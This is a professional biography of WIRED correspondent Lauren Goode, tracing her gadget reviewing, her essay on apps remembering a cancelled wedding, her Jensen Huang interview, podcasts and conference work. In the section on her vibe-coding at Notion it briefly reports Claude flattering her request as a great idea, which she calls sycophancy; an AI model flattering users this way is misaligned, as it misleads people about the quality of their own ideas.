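# Lauren Goode: a professional biography of the WIRED technology journalist

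## Product reviewer at AllThingsD, Re/code and The Verge, 2008 to 2018

Lauren Goode is an American technology journalist and a senior correspondent at WIRED, a magazine and website about how technology affects culture, the economy and politics. She covers Silicon Valley, and her speaker page for HumanX's April 2026 AI conference listed her subjects as artificial intelligence, venture capital, startups, workplace culture, and Bay Area people and trends. Before joining WIRED in 2018, she worked in television and then spent about six years mostly reviewing gadgets at AllThingsD, Re/code and The Verge.

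### Cable television and the Wall Street Journal

Goode graduated from Clark University in Worcester, Massachusetts, in 2003 with a degree in English. According to the university's alumni profile, *Lauren Goode ’03 stays wired to the tech world*, she went to Clark to play basketball and first edited video in a class there on Apple's Final Cut Pro software. She also has a master's degree from Stanford University, in communications according to the business journalism site Talking Biz News (2018) and in journalism according to the Computer History Museum's *Lauren Goode*. These may well be the same degree, since Stanford teaches journalism in its communication department.

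Goode's first media jobs were in cable television in New York, including at A&E and ESPN. Editing at A&E required equipment that cost many thousands of dollars. She told Clark University that by 2018 every video producer she knew used a desktop computer with off-the-shelf software, and anybody could make a film on a phone, a change she called "the democratization of technology".

Goode was a multimedia producer and reporter from 2008 to 2011 at the Wall Street Journal Digital Network, the group of Dow Jones websites that included the newspaper's own. Newspapers were then working out whether they could make live video. She helped the Journal launch its streaming programmes, and produced and co-hosted one of them, a technology show called "Digits".

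"Digits" aired live at 1 p.m. Eastern every weekday. Adweek, in *More Live Video for WSJ Digital*, described it as an offshoot of the Journal's technology blog of the same name and named Stacey Delo of the sister site MarketWatch as its host at launch. The production was cheap. VideoNuze, in *WSJ Launches "Digits" Video Series*, noted the Skype calls, personal video cameras and plain newsroom set, and judged that nobody would mistake the show for broadcast journalism, though it was well above the usual standard for the web. The Journal already had some audience for such video. An earlier series, "News Hub", had accounted for 1 million of the network's 5.5 million video streams in one month.

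Goode settled on technology as a subject at the Journal. She began covering industry conferences and interviewing their speakers when Twitter and Uber were young and the iPhone had only been on sale since 2007. "I realized this area was fascinating," she told Clark University.

### AllThingsD and the move to Re/code

AllThingsD was a technology news site owned by Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher. Walt Mossberg and Kara Swisher started it in 2007 as an extension of a conference they had run since 2003. Swisher was known for breaking news about Silicon Valley companies. Mossberg had written the Journal's Personal Technology column since 1991, and he wrote his reviews more for potential buyers than for engineers.

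The site expanded its reviews section in March 2012. Roush (2012), in *All Things Digital expands review section*, reported that it had redesigned the section and named Goode senior tech reviewer, the first member of a new reviews team. The section had previously relied on Mossberg and Katie Boehret, another Journal reviewer, and Boehret now became its editor. The team was to add more reviewers and publish several reviews a week. Goode worked alongside Mossberg, the best-known consumer reviewer in American newspapers, doing the same kind of work at a faster pace.

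Mossberg mentored her at both the Journal and AllThingsD, according to The Mac Observer's *TMO Background Mode Interview with The Verge Senior Editor Lauren Goode*. Goode has given Swisher equal credit, saying of the pair in the Clark University profile, "They took me under their wing."

The arrangement with Dow Jones lasted less than two more years. On September 19, 2013, the Journal's managing editor, Gerard Baker, announced that neither side would renew the contract when it ran out in December. In his statement, which Roush (2013) printed in full in *WSJ confirms Mossberg leaving paper*, Baker called the separation mutual and promised 20 new reviewers, reporters, editors and other staff for the Journal's own digital coverage. Mossberg wanted "a more independent structure", Information Today reported in *The Wall Street Journal and AllThingsD Part Ways*.

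Money had caused tension for years. Roush (2013) relayed a Bloomberg report that the two founders took slightly more than half of the conference revenue, under terms that predated News Corp.'s purchase of Dow Jones, and that Rupert Murdoch and other News Corp. executives disliked the deal. The conference also brought in most of the money. Tickets to the 2013 event cost $5,500 each and brought in $2.75 million, which works out at 500 seats, and sponsors paid even more. The website earned $3 million to $4 million a year from advertising, mostly through deals that ran across other Dow Jones sites; alone, it would have made about $1 million. Dean Starkman, who collected these figures from Bloomberg in CJR's *AllThingsD and the limits of the personal franchise news model* (2013), argued that sites built around star reporters depended heavily on the big organisations that had developed them, and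 that AllThingsD was no model for journalists in general.

Primack (2014), in *NBC and Terry Semel back new Swisher/Mossberg site*, reported that the entire AllThingsD staff had followed the founders to the new site, Re/code, which opened on January 2, 2014. NBCUniversal's news division and Windsor Media, the firm of former Yahoo chief Terry Semel, each took a stake of under 25% in Re/code's parent company, Revere Digital. Re/code kept AllThingsD's mix of news, reviews and conferences.

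Goode became its managing editor for consumer technology coverage. *Lauren Goode*, her guest page for the public radio programme Science Friday, shortened the title to managing editor of reviews and placed her in New York. She continued to test products herself after the promotion, and some of her best-documented reviews come from this period.

### Testing wearables at Re/code

In February 2015 she reviewed three new Fitbit wristbands, the Charge, the Charge HR and the Surge. The Charge HR and the Surge measured heart rate, so she compared their readings with those of a chest strap. The strap was a sensible comparison because it picks up the heart's electrical signal, whereas a wristband shines light into the skin to estimate the pulse from blood flow, and movement easily disturbs that method. According to Wearables Insider (2015), the wristbands rarely agreed with the strap and read about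 20% low. At a true heart rate of 150 beats a minute, a wristband reading 20% low would show 120, enough to mislead anyone who trains by heart rate.

Her smaller complaints were that the Charge's clasp was annoying and that the Surge, the most expensive of the three, was bulky. Wearables Insider questioned whether her criticism of the Surge was fair, and remarked that she had not pursued the question of accuracy further. The second point has some merit, since a test by one reviewer, though it can reveal a problem, cannot establish the average error across thousands of buyers.

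Two months later, Goode reviewed the first Apple Watch. Apple had lent it to a small group of reviewers before the launch, and their reviews appeared together on April 8, 2015. For hers, "A Week on the Wrist", she wore the $549 stainless steel model for a week. On one of those days she got up at 5:15 a.m., exercised with it for an hour, used its maps on her commute, and then made calls and received notifications on it. She warned readers that they would have to learn how to use it, and compared the experience to using an iPhone for the first time, in a passage that Fortune (2015) quoted.

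Other sites drew different conclusions from Goode's review of the Apple Watch. Wearables Insider, in *The flood of major reviews of the Apple Watch is coming in* (2015), counted her among the enthusiasts. MacRumors, in *Apple Watch Review Roundup* (2015), picked out her doubts: the watch needed an iPhone 5 or later, plenty of people would not want a wrist "pulsing with notifications", and smartwatches could feel like "a solution in search of a problem". The review supports both readings. She thought Apple had designed the watch well, and The Next Web quoted her line about its becoming "the second thing you reach for when you roll out of bed", but she was much less sure that most people needed one. She closed by advising readers to think of it as a piece of technology that would change with each software update, and probably not as an heirloom.

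A week was too short to judge the watch as a fitness device, so she returned to that question in a second article on April 20. By then she had been on what she called a "workout spree" for several weeks. MacDailyNews, in *How Apple Watch stacks up as a health and fitness tracker* (2015), quoted her list: runs indoors and outdoors, a 5K road race, spin classes, yoga, weights and a hilly hike near her home. She kept her iPhone close for most of it but deliberately left it behind a few times, which was a harder test because the first Apple Watch relied on the phone for GPS and a mobile connection. She concluded that the watch was a capable tracker, "especially for a smartwatch".

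### The Verge

Re/code was independent for less than seventeen months. On May 26, 2015, Vox Media, the owner of The Verge, announced that it was buying the company for stock. Re/code was influential but small. It had 1.5 million American visitors in April 2015, compared with 53.2 million for Vox Media's sites, according to Kokalitcheva (2015) in *Online publisher Vox acquires tech news site Recode*. In a statement quoted in Chang's *Tech news site Re/code acquired by Vox Media*, Mossberg called the sale "by far the best fit" for Re/code and its conferences.

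After the purchase, Vox Media had two technology sites and needed to distinguish them. Re/code would cover the business of technology, and The Verge would cover products and their place in people's lives. Reviews belonged at The Verge, so Goode, Boehret and Bonnie Cha joined its staff, while Mossberg would write for both sites. The rest of Re/code stayed as it was. Roush (2015), in *Vox Media, parent of The Verge, acquires Re/code*, reported that Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, called moving the reviewers the "one change" he was making.

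Goode was a senior technology editor at The Verge for almost three years. She specialised in wearables, smartphones, apps and laptops. She also took part in "Screen Drive", a video series about cars, and co-hosted the podcast "Too Embarrassed to Ask" with Swisher. Her most consequential review there was of another Apple Watch.

The Series 3, which Apple released in September 2017, was its first watch with its own LTE (4G) connection, so owners could make calls without having their phone nearby. The cellular model cost $399 plus a $10 monthly fee to a phone company, while the version without cellular cost $329 (Fortune, 2017). Goode had left her phone behind as an experiment in 2015, and Apple was now promoting the ability to do so as the main reason to buy the watch.

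Goode wrote, "In reality, my Apple Watch Series 3 with LTE failed at the LTE part." Away from the phone, the watch was supposed to switch smoothly from Bluetooth to Wi-Fi to the mobile network. Instead, it sometimes joined a Wi-Fi network without properly logging in, which left it with no internet access. It then did not switch to LTE, so she could not make calls or get data. 9to5Mac reported that the fault recurred on a replacement watch, which made a design problem much more likely than a single bad unit. Apple then acknowledged the fault and said it was working on a fix.

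The connection was her main objection, but she also found that music streaming was not ready, that the watch had no built-in way to stream podcasts and that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was unreliable. iClarified quoted the verdict, "You can't rest easy with the Apple Watch 3 yet."

Clark University credited her review with prompting Apple's statement and wrote that a software update two weeks later fixed the faults she had identified. She deserves a good part of that credit, since Apple responded after The Verge had seen the problem on both watches, but Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal and other reviewers also had connection trouble. Apple's shares fell 1.7% to $156.07 on the day the reviews appeared, and Fortune (2017) linked the fall to the watch. That is weak evidence for the influence of any one review, because several critical ones came out at once and a share price can move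 that far for many other reasons.

Goode also hosted "Next Level", a Verge video series about innovation in technology. In one episode she looked at an Airbus concept for modular aircraft cabins, or "pods". The series drew on her experience in television and at "Digits", and it let her cover ideas that nobody could yet buy or test. It won a Northern California Area Emmy Award for technology reporting. A Clark University profile dates the award to June 2 without giving a year, but it must be 2018 because the profile places her Series 3 review in "last fall".

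By the time of the award, she had left The Verge for WIRED, which hired her in March 2018. She started there in early April. Around that time, while Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data was widely in the news, she told Clark University that the industry was entering a "self-correction phase" in which people were looking hard at what their use of its tools meant. She thought a rival could still displace Facebook one day. But for the moment, she said, it had people's attention whenever they were bored and reached for an app, and it had been "uncannily good" at buying its challengers or copying their features.

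## Reporting at WIRED, from consumer products to AI companies

WIRED hired Goode for roughly the job she already had at The Verge. Talking Biz News reported that she would be a senior gear writer ("gear" is the magazine's word for the things it reviews), write online and in print, and develop a video series. When Goode announced the move on March 23, 2018, she used the broader title "Senior Writer". "Gear" was soon dropped from her title, and Clark University called her a senior writer that same year.

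WIRED later promoted her to senior correspondent, at some point between November 2021 and November 2025. In November 2021, her speaker page for AWE, an augmented reality conference, still described her as a senior writer who covered products, services and technology trends. An undated biography in Worth magazine gives the same title and a similar beat that also includes apps. By November 2025, her Bluesky profile read "Senior Correspondent covering Silicon Valley and its impact beyond". Her speaker page for the April 2026 HumanX conference also gave her title as senior correspondent.

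Her subjects had begun to change before the first of those mentions of the new title. In a 2021 essay about how apps respond when a person's life changes, she was still writing about consumer products, but she had become more interested in the companies behind them and in how they make money. She interviewed the head of Nvidia, the AI chip company, in 2024, and by the summer of 2025 she was writing code with AI at a software firm.

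### The cancelled wedding

In May 2019 Goode ended an eight-year relationship and called off a wedding, but her apps kept showing her reminders of the wedding as if it were still planned. She described the experience in April 2021 in *I Called Off My Wedding. The Internet Will Never Forget*, which is partly memoir and partly a reported article about the software behind the reminders.

The essay opens with a fried egg, Goode's breakfast on the morning of the break-up. She photographed it because she photographed everything, and a photo app later showed her the picture as a "memory". It is a good example because the picture looks harmless. Software that searched her albums for rings, dresses or her former partner's face would have let it through, because only Goode knew what the date meant.

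A Google engineer told Goode that the company built its Memories feature, which resurfaces old pictures, partly because people took so many photos and never looked at them again, according to Pixel Envy's *The Internet Does Not Let You Forget*. Goode described the motive more harshly, writing that photo apps were using memories "to boost engagement and make a buck off nostalgia", a line quoted in Engadget's *Recommended Reading*. Both accounts can be true, since a feature that gets people to look at neglected photos also gets them to open the app.

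Advertising was a separate problem. While planning the wedding, Goode had used WeddingWire, a site where couples look for venues, DJs and other suppliers. For the essay, she revisited the site while on the phone with Jeremy Tillman, the president of Ghostery, which makes a browser extension that lists the trackers on a web page. A tracker is code from an outside company, often an advertising business, that records a visit and links it to an identifier for the browser or the person. On one wedding DJ's page, similar to dozens Goode had opened in 2019, Ghostery identified at least 16 trackers, including Google Ads, DoubleClick and Facebook Custom Audience.

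Her argument about old signals depends on what happened when she stopped. Every visit had added to the evidence that she was getting married, but cancelling the wedding left no comparable trace. In the data, a woman who has stopped looking for DJs may look the same as a woman who has booked one. So the systems kept using the last strong signal they had. Goode called the internet "personalized, but not personal" because it responded to what she had clicked on, whether or not it still applied to her.

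Tillman said this kind of information persists because marketers value news of a wedding or a baby far more than an interest in shoes. He thought the most valuable data also felt the most intrusive. He told Goode that the "ghost life cycle" of a person she had never become was following her around the web.

She wanted "a chisel, not a sledgehammer". If she emptied her photo albums, she would lose the good parts of those years along with the bad. She could try to delete her WeddingWire account, but marketers already had the data. Drawing on the writer André Aciman, she argued that people who tear out too much of themselves to heal quickly end up feeling nothing, which she called a waste. She was willing to keep the past if she could control which parts of it she saw and when.

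Goode's experience was evidently not an isolated case, as researchers who study break-ups have described similar problems. The 2024 paper *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* summarises earlier work showing that recommendation algorithms can add to distress by promoting content about a former partner regardless of the break-up. *Dissolving a Digital Relationship* (2026) cites research by Pinter and colleagues on upsetting reminders of past relationships on Facebook.

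According to the 2024 paper, most people either keep all their digital possessions after a break-up or throw them all out on impulse, because they cannot yet judge them calmly. Her remedy is not much use to them at that point. It might help a year or two later, but by then the photos and messages may be scattered over several devices and services, each with its own controls.

An app can leave out painful reminders if the user goes through and marks them one at a time. Or the company can infer that the relationship has ended, which means learning even more about the user's private life. Goode's chisel belongs to the first approach, which leaves the work to the user but is probably the better choice for anyone who objects to 16 trackers on a DJ's page.

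Several sites recommended the essay. Longreads called it fascinating, Pixel Envy called it "phenomenal", Engadget put it in its weekly reading list, and Longform selected it that April. Within three months it was also course material, as a chapter of *Social Media & the Self: An Open Reader*, which mediastudies.press published on July 15, 2021. In October, Peter O'Dowd interviewed Goode on the public radio programme "Here & Now", and WBUR published the segment as *The internet never forgets* (2021).

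### The interview with Jensen Huang

Goode spent nearly 90 minutes with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, at the company's campus in Santa Clara. The interview ran in WIRED's May–June 2024 print issue as *The Nerd-King Vibes of Jensen Huang*. Nvidia had become known for making graphics processing units, or GPUs, for video games. A GPU draws a scene by processing huge numbers of small triangles at the same time, and its ability to do many simple calculations at once also made it suitable for training neural networks. By 2024 technology companies could not buy as many of Nvidia's chips as they wanted.

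Goode opened by joking that talking to Jensen Huang "should come with a warning label", because she had left the room convinced that robots, medical marvels, self-driving cars and chatbots with memories were all on their way. She had been "Jensen-pilled", internet slang for converted. Two days later she watched him win over a room of biotech investors by teasing them that biologists were an angry crowd.

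With the joke, Goode tells readers that her interviewee is extremely persuasive and that they should discount what he says accordingly. Longport, an investor site, summarised the interview and reported, as if she had been serious, that the conversation had left her full of anticipation for the future.

Huang's own forecasts were mostly about computing on a larger scale. He told her that Nvidia was turning the "AI factory" into a product. Many customers share the computers in an ordinary data centre, but an AI factory would be "much more like a power generator", Huang said. He expected these factories to be everywhere one day, with cloud companies building some and Nvidia others. A carmaker, for instance, would have one factory for its cars and another for its AI. He said Elon Musk was already working this way. The Decoder's *Nvidia is building "AI factories"* treated this as the news in the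 interview, but said that Huang had unfortunately not explained what an AI factory could do.

He also said Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, would arrive that year with "off-the-chart" performance. He did not expect Nvidia to meet demand in 2024 and thought it unlikely to do so in 2025. In his view, computing as a whole was not limited by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

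Nvidia's Blackwell was supposed to make training AI models much cheaper. Huang said that once training is cheaper, "people can scale up the models they want to train". Total spending could then stay the same or rise, and much of it would go to Nvidia. His forecasts may have been sincere, but they were also a sales plan, so they are where readers most need Goode's warning.

The interview also touched on robotics and trade, though Longport's summary is limited evidence of what Huang said about either. It paraphrases him as saying that Nvidia was making breakthroughs in basic robot technology and that humanoid robots might be close. Asked whether American restrictions on chip exports would push China to make its own better AI chips, he replied noncommittally that China had many competitive assets.

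Export controls have since become a much more awkward subject for Huang. Wright (2026) recounts in *The Biggest Questions Jensen Huang Will Face in Congress This Week* that he resigned on November 12, 2026, and was back in the job less than two weeks later. Members of Congress arranged to question him in early December about his resignation and return. Part of the background is a federal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre firm, over the alleged smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips into China. Goode, who had covered Nvidia for more than two years by then, discussed Huang on a podcast in November 2026.

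### Two days of vibe coding at Notion

Goode's next approach to AI was closer to her old reviewing. For "Why Did a $10 Billion Startup Let Me Vibe-Code for Them?", which WIRED published in August 2025, she persuaded her editors to let her spend two days vibe coding at Notion, a San Francisco company that makes software for notes, documents and shared projects. Vibe coding means telling an AI model in ordinary language what software to build and having it write most or all of the code.

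Her smaller tasks included helping to make a Mermaid diagram expandable (Mermaid is a tool that draws charts from typed text) and alphabetizing a list of dog breeds. Then Notion let her build anything she liked, which she found unnerving. She chose a to-do list that a user could start in one step. The user would open the app and type "to do reorder pet food", and Notion's AI would determine what to do with it. The feature would also check other recent to-do lists to avoid duplicating errands. FlowingData, a blog about data and statistics, quoted her description of the plan.

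Goode used Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which the Claude model writes and edits a program's files itself. As code scrolled down the screen, she felt she was "crushing it", but the feature kept producing duplicates.

Goode's logic was backwards. A rule that adds an item only if it is missing from recent lists prevents duplicates. If the condition is reversed, the program adds an item because it is already there, and each new copy can trigger another. Her exact instruction may have gone wrong in some other way, but a small wording error like this can produce an endless list. She wondered whether to blame herself or the AI.

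Brian, a product designer at Notion, told her to pretend she was talking to a smart intern. Simon Last, one of the company's founders, had similarly compared running AI coding apps to managing a group of interns who learned fast. So Goode reversed her logic and described in more detail how the feature should behave. Claude told her it was a great idea, which she attributed to sycophancy, and started again. Forty minutes later, she and her companions had a working prototype. Longreads, which recommended this article too, quoted the $7 bill from Claude Code's counter.

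Seven dollars is very little for a prototype, but it doesn't include the time of the Notion staff who sat with Goode. Employees also told her that other projects cost much more, particularly when programmers let the AI run for hours. A prototype is also the easy part, because somebody at Notion would still have had to check the code, fit it into a product with many users and fix it when it broke.

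Goode asked who was to blame, and the mistake was mostly hers, as she said herself. But comparing the software to an intern is a little generous. Claude built a to-do list that repeated itself, while a bright human intern would probably have asked why anybody wanted one.

Goode's main conclusion about skill from this was that people can be vague with one another and still get by, but have to tell AI coding models exactly what they want. She compared vibe coding to journalism, since a reporter also keeps prodding for more detail and asking to see the documents, and this helps to explain why she took to it. She did not need to know a programming language, but her first attempt showed that it takes skill to notice that a result is wrong and describe the right one. She also enjoyed being a beginner and being bad at something more or less in private.

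### Jobs, writing and her own views on AI

Of the people in the article, Notion's engineers were the most confident about jobs. One compared the alarm about AI to the alarm when compilers arrived. Compilers, which translate human-readable code into machine instructions, spared programmers much tedious manual work. He thought AI would make every programmer 100 times as productive, rather than let one person replace 100 programmers. His manager agreed that everybody was simply doing more. Another engineer said that big problems still took planning and collaboration, and that vibe coding was mainly useful for trying out new features quickly.

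The compiler argument works only if demand for software grows about as fast as productivity does. If each programmer can do 100 times as much and customers want ten times as much, a company needs far fewer programmers. Demand may well grow enough, as the engineer hoped, since cheaper software created a great deal of new demand in the past, but the comparison with compilers isn't enough to show that it will.

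Goode's view was similar to theirs but less certain. She tended to believe that people would stay involved, and that workplaces would still want those with very specialised skills or deep knowledge of a subject. But she added, "I want it to be true, anyway," which suggests that her optimism was partly hope. Almost everyone she knew was worried about their job.

*Much Ado About Vibe Coding*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, quoted these passages at length, called the article "a very interesting read" and invited programmers to describe their own experience. Several agreed with the intern comparison. A senior iPhone app developer found Claude Code knowledgeable but scatterbrained and overconfident, somewhere between a junior and a mid-level colleague. Others were delighted to have built games and household tools they could never have written themselves.

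In one reply, a developer with 15 years' experience who was under pressure to use Claude at work went further than the Notion engineers had with Goode. He compared himself to a baker whose boss now buys in the bread and has him check the loaves. The bread was fine and he still had a job, but he had lost the part of it he loved. Headcounts don't measure this kind of loss. This is one person's account, and plenty of other commenters were enjoying themselves, but it suggests that Goode and the engineers were asking too narrow a question when they asked whether humans would stay in the loop.

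AI coding has advanced so much since her visit that Fortune was writing of a "coding revolution" by early 2026, and by the end of that year AI agents were often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Her to-do list now seems to belong to an early stage, when a person still watched the code being written. But her point about saying exactly what one wants still applies, since an agent that works alone for hours can do much more work based on a badly worded instruction.

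She was firmer about using AI in her own writing. When an engineer at Notion asked over lunch whether she used ChatGPT to write her articles, she answered, "Never." She said this was a matter of principle, separate from whether an AI could produce passable prose. She also blamed changes to search engines, and the AI summaries that now accompany results, for a collapse in traffic to news sites. That gives her a direct interest in the subject, which she openly acknowledged.

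These views are about work, skill and the news business. In the passages other publications have quoted from the Notion article and the Huang interview, Goode takes no position on AI safety or regulation. She comes closest in the opening of the Huang piece, where she says that computers will eventually overtake people, "depending on which technologist you talk to".

Goode refuses to let AI write for her, but Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant, used her name in an AI feature called "Expert Review." The feature launched in August 2025, the month her Notion article came out, and presented editing advice in connection with well-known writers, including Stephen King and Carl Sagan. Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* reported that The Verge had found the names of several technology journalists in the feature, including Goode's. Grammarly's support page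 had a disclaimer that the references implied no affiliation or endorsement, but Platformer called the design highly misleading. Grammarly had also used the name of Platformer's founder, Casey Newton.

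## Podcasts, conference stages and broadcast appearances

Between early 2016 and December 2025, Goode hosted or co-hosted four podcasts while working full time as a reviewer and then a reporter. She has also interviewed technology executives on conference stages and explained new gadgets on public radio.

### "Too Embarrassed to Ask"

Goode and Kara Swisher started the podcast "Too Embarrassed to Ask" in early 2016, when Goode was at The Verge and Swisher at Recode. Episodes came out every Friday. The hosts, often with a guest, answered questions that listeners tweeted to Recode with the hashtag #TooEmbarrassed. The original description, which the audio directory LearnOutLoud now files under Swisher's *Pivot Podcast*, described the show as "straight talk about the latest gadgets and products".

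Goode and Swisher started with whatever their listeners did not understand, rather than with a product, as a reviewer would. In an early 2018 episode about cryptocurrency, Adam Ludwin, the chief executive of the blockchain company Chain, explained to them what a blockchain was, how bitcoin differed from related products, and what happens in an initial coin offering (ICO), in which a company raises money by selling new digital tokens.

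Phone addiction came up repeatedly that winter. Catherine Price, who wrote *How to Break Up With Your Phone*, told the hosts and Swisher's son Louie that people needed to change their attitude to the problem rather than take a "tech detox". At Code Media, a Recode conference in Huntington Beach, California, Goode also asked startup founders, investors and other attendees about their own addictions.

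By March 2018 the show had moved some way from gadgets to follow the news. Recode's Kurt Wagner came on to explain the Cambridge Analytica scandal shortly after he and Swisher had interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Then, in her last episode as co-host, Goode counted down her favourite episodes. According to Recode, they included an interview with Doug Evans, the founder of the juice-machine company Juicero, and Swisher's admission that she was addicted to her phone. The countdown came out just before an episode about the April 3 shooting at YouTube's headquarters, so Goode must have left around the end of March, days before she started at WIRED.

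Swisher carried on for four months with Recode colleagues and outside guests. Goode returned for the final episode on August 3, 2018, and she and Swisher discussed wearables, Facebook's year of scandals and their cats. The archive page for Recode's *Too Embarrassed to Ask* (2018) gives a total of more than 150 episodes but incorrectly dates the finale to April 8, 2018.

### Gadget Lab and "Get WIRED"

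At WIRED, Goode became co-host of Gadget Lab, the magazine's weekly consumer technology podcast, with the editor Michael Calore. She was co-hosting by November 2021, according to her AWE speaker page from that month. In a typical episode of about half an hour, Goode and Calore discussed a story with the colleague who had been reporting it, and then everyone recommended something, often unrelated to technology. Goode's recommendations in the episode notes for WIRED's *Uncanny Valley* (2024), the name under which the old episodes now appear, include mineral sunscreen, oatmeal and the Italian chickpea dish pasta e ceci.

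The episode of September 22, 2022 was about Peloton's new rowing machine, which Goode had written about for WIRED. Peloton had sold many exercise bikes and treadmills early in the pandemic, but demand collapsed as people went out again and several accidents on its equipment made the news. Brian Barrett, who was about to leave his post as executive editor of news, joined Goode and Calore to discuss whether the rower could save the company.

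Goode sometimes discussed her own reporting. In August 2022 she told Calore about companies that sold NFTs (blockchain records of who owns a digital item) as videos preloaded in picture frames. Buying an NFT usually meant setting up a cryptocurrency wallet and paying transaction fees, and the frames spared customers the trouble. Goode, though no longer a product reviewer by title, had one on her kitchen counter that played a loop of the basketball player Steph Curry.

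She also hosted "Get WIRED", which her AWE biography called the magazine's flagship podcast, giving her two WIRED shows in 2021. Roush's undated post *Wired's Goode*, which reprints part of an interview she gave to Zócalo, already described her as the host of "Get WIRED". The post is probably from 2020, since Goode talks in it about health and racism as the emergencies of the moment.

In the Zócalo interview, she said the recent work she was proudest of was a conversation with former vice president Al Gore. She and her colleague Adam Rogers had talked to him about climate policy, which she thought people treated as a lower priority when other crises felt more urgent. She also described internal meetings where WIRED's writers analyzed their own and other publications' profiles to see how the reporters had approached them.

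### Uncanny Valley

Goode and Calore made the last episode of Gadget Lab on October 17, 2024. It was about AI collars that are supposed to put a pet's needs into words, although the words are only a guess at what the animal wants. In the episode notes, *Some Personal News* (2024), WIRED promised a third co-host, a new title and "a new angle on our coverage".

The third host was Zoë Schiffer, and the new title was *Uncanny Valley*, a pun on Silicon Valley and the term for the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. The first full episode came out on October 31. The show's introduction offered "an insider look at the people, power, and influence of Silicon Valley".

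In the first four episodes, the hosts discussed Zuckerberg's new taste for gold chains and oversized T-shirts, technology companies' demands that staff return to the office, rich men's attempts to live forever, and whether Silicon Valley is as libertarian as its reputation suggests. None of these episodes was about a product, whereas Gadget Lab had covered Google's new Pixel phones, Apple's September product launch and Ring's doorbell cameras over the previous three months.

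The show changed less than its new name suggests. The episode list for Uncanny Valley (2024), which runs back into the Gadget Lab period, shows that by its last summer the old show was already covering subjects far from gadgets, including copies of the weight-loss drug Ozempic, the Atlantic current that keeps northern Europe's winters mild, and the rise and fall of the e-cigarette company Juul.

The kind of question the hosts asked changed more. When Gadget Lab discussed Instagram in July 2022, the complaint was one any user might have, that the app was pushing short videos and showing fewer posts from friends. In "Mark Zuckerberg's Midlife Crisis", the first episode of Uncanny Valley, the hosts asked what Zuckerberg's clothes had to do with the future of Meta, the parent company of Instagram and Facebook.

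A chief executive's wardrobe is weak evidence about a company with billions of users, so this was not the best example of the new approach. The office episode a week later had a better question, whether working in person makes employees more productive, because research could help answer it. The new show still suited Goode, who had interviewed Jensen Huang of Nvidia that spring and was already writing more about the people who ran the industry.

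She hosted Uncanny Valley for a little under fourteen months. On December 18, 2025, WIRED released "Introducing A New Chapter for Uncanny Valley", an episode in which she and Calore discussed what they would be watching in technology in the coming year and what they thought should be left behind, and gave listeners "some news".

On January 22, 2026, WIRED (2026) introduced Barrett, who had returned to the magazine and was now its executive editor, and Leah Feiger as co-hosts alongside Schiffer, the only one of the original three to stay. Their first episode together covered Trump at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the immigration agency ICE, AI companies' spending on the midterm elections, and advertising in ChatGPT. The podcast, which had been reviewing phones eighteen months earlier, was now largely about national politics.

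### Back as a guest

Goode returned to Uncanny Valley on November 16, 2026, to talk about Huang's resignation from Nvidia four days earlier. He had stepped down after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom, according to US intelligence, China's Ministry of State Security had recruited. The regular hosts had already put out two episodes on November 12, one about the affair and Nvidia's falling share price and a bonus episode about what his departure meant for its rivals.

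In her episode, Goode spoke for about 33 minutes with Katie Drummond, WIRED's global editorial director. WIRED (2026) introduced her as a senior correspondent who had closely followed Huang's rise and fall, and linked to her "interviews with Jensen Huang over the years", so she had also interviewed him outside the 2024 profile. She was a good guest to bring back because few reporters had spent as much time with Huang.

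The episode was called "This Isn't The Last We Will Hear from Jensen Huang", and within a week, on November 23, Nvidia announced that it was reinstating him. Wright (2026), in *Jensen Huang Is Becoming a Problem for Trump's Hands-Off AI Agenda*, reported that Trump had personally assured the company's board that Huang's return posed no threat to national security. Ten days later, Huang spent three hours before the Senate Banking Committee, where he repeatedly said that he could not recall important details about Nvidia's overseas business.

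### Conference stages

On November 10, 2021, Goode opened the second day of the Augmented World Expo (AWE) with a 25-minute session on the main stage. She appeared with Bobby Murphy, co-founder and chief technology officer of Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, and Brielle Garcia of Taco Lamp. Garcia designs augmented reality effects, which add digital images to a view of the real world.

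The first question was "What is the Metaverse?" Less than two weeks before, Facebook had renamed itself Meta and declared that the metaverse, a shared virtual world, was its future. Murphy said that Snap had never used the term for its work. According to AWE's recap (2021), he said the company was building towards "this AR future" and that hundreds of millions of people were already playing with augmented reality to express themselves and talk to friends. He also discussed Snap's Spectacles glasses and why he thought augmented reality was more accessible than virtual reality.

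According to Boland's summary in *AWE Talks* (2021), Murphy presented Snap as a camera company, which is why its app opens straight to the camera. Brands pay Snap for sponsored "lenses", the effects that Snapchat adds to the camera image, and outside developers make many of the others with Lens Studio, a free tool. Garcia gave the practical example of a lens that shows restaurant customers what the dishes on a menu look like.

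Both accounts come from the conference's organisers, who had good reason to record what Snap wanted to say about itself. They give Murphy's answers at length but include almost nothing about how Goode pressed him. Her opening question was still useful, because Murphy had to say in public whether Snap was following its much larger rival, and he distanced the company from it.

Goode's subject had changed by the time of HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco from April 6 to 9, 2026. Both of her sessions there were about the machinery AI runs on. After the event, HumanX's speaker page listed them among her previous sessions, which is good evidence that she took part. The descriptions give only the planned subjects, not what anyone said.

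On April 7 she was on the main stage with Mark Papermaster, chief technology officer of the chip company AMD, and Sumit Sadana, chief business officer of the memory-chip maker Micron. The session, "The Silicon Shift Driving the Next Wave of AI", covered how computing, memory and power efficiency must change as models grow. The pairing made sense because a faster AMD processor is of limited use if it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. HumanX also scheduled a separate question session for the two executives at noon that day.

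The next morning Goode had a 20-minute session with Rodrigo Liang of SambaNova Systems, which builds AI chips and the computers that use them. The session, "The AI Infrastructure Reckoning", was about the cost of inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or do work. Because a company pays for inference every time somebody uses the model, a popular product's inference bill can exceed the one-time cost of training. According to the programme, inference had already become the larger cost across the industry, and better systems would matter more than bigger models in the next phase of AI.

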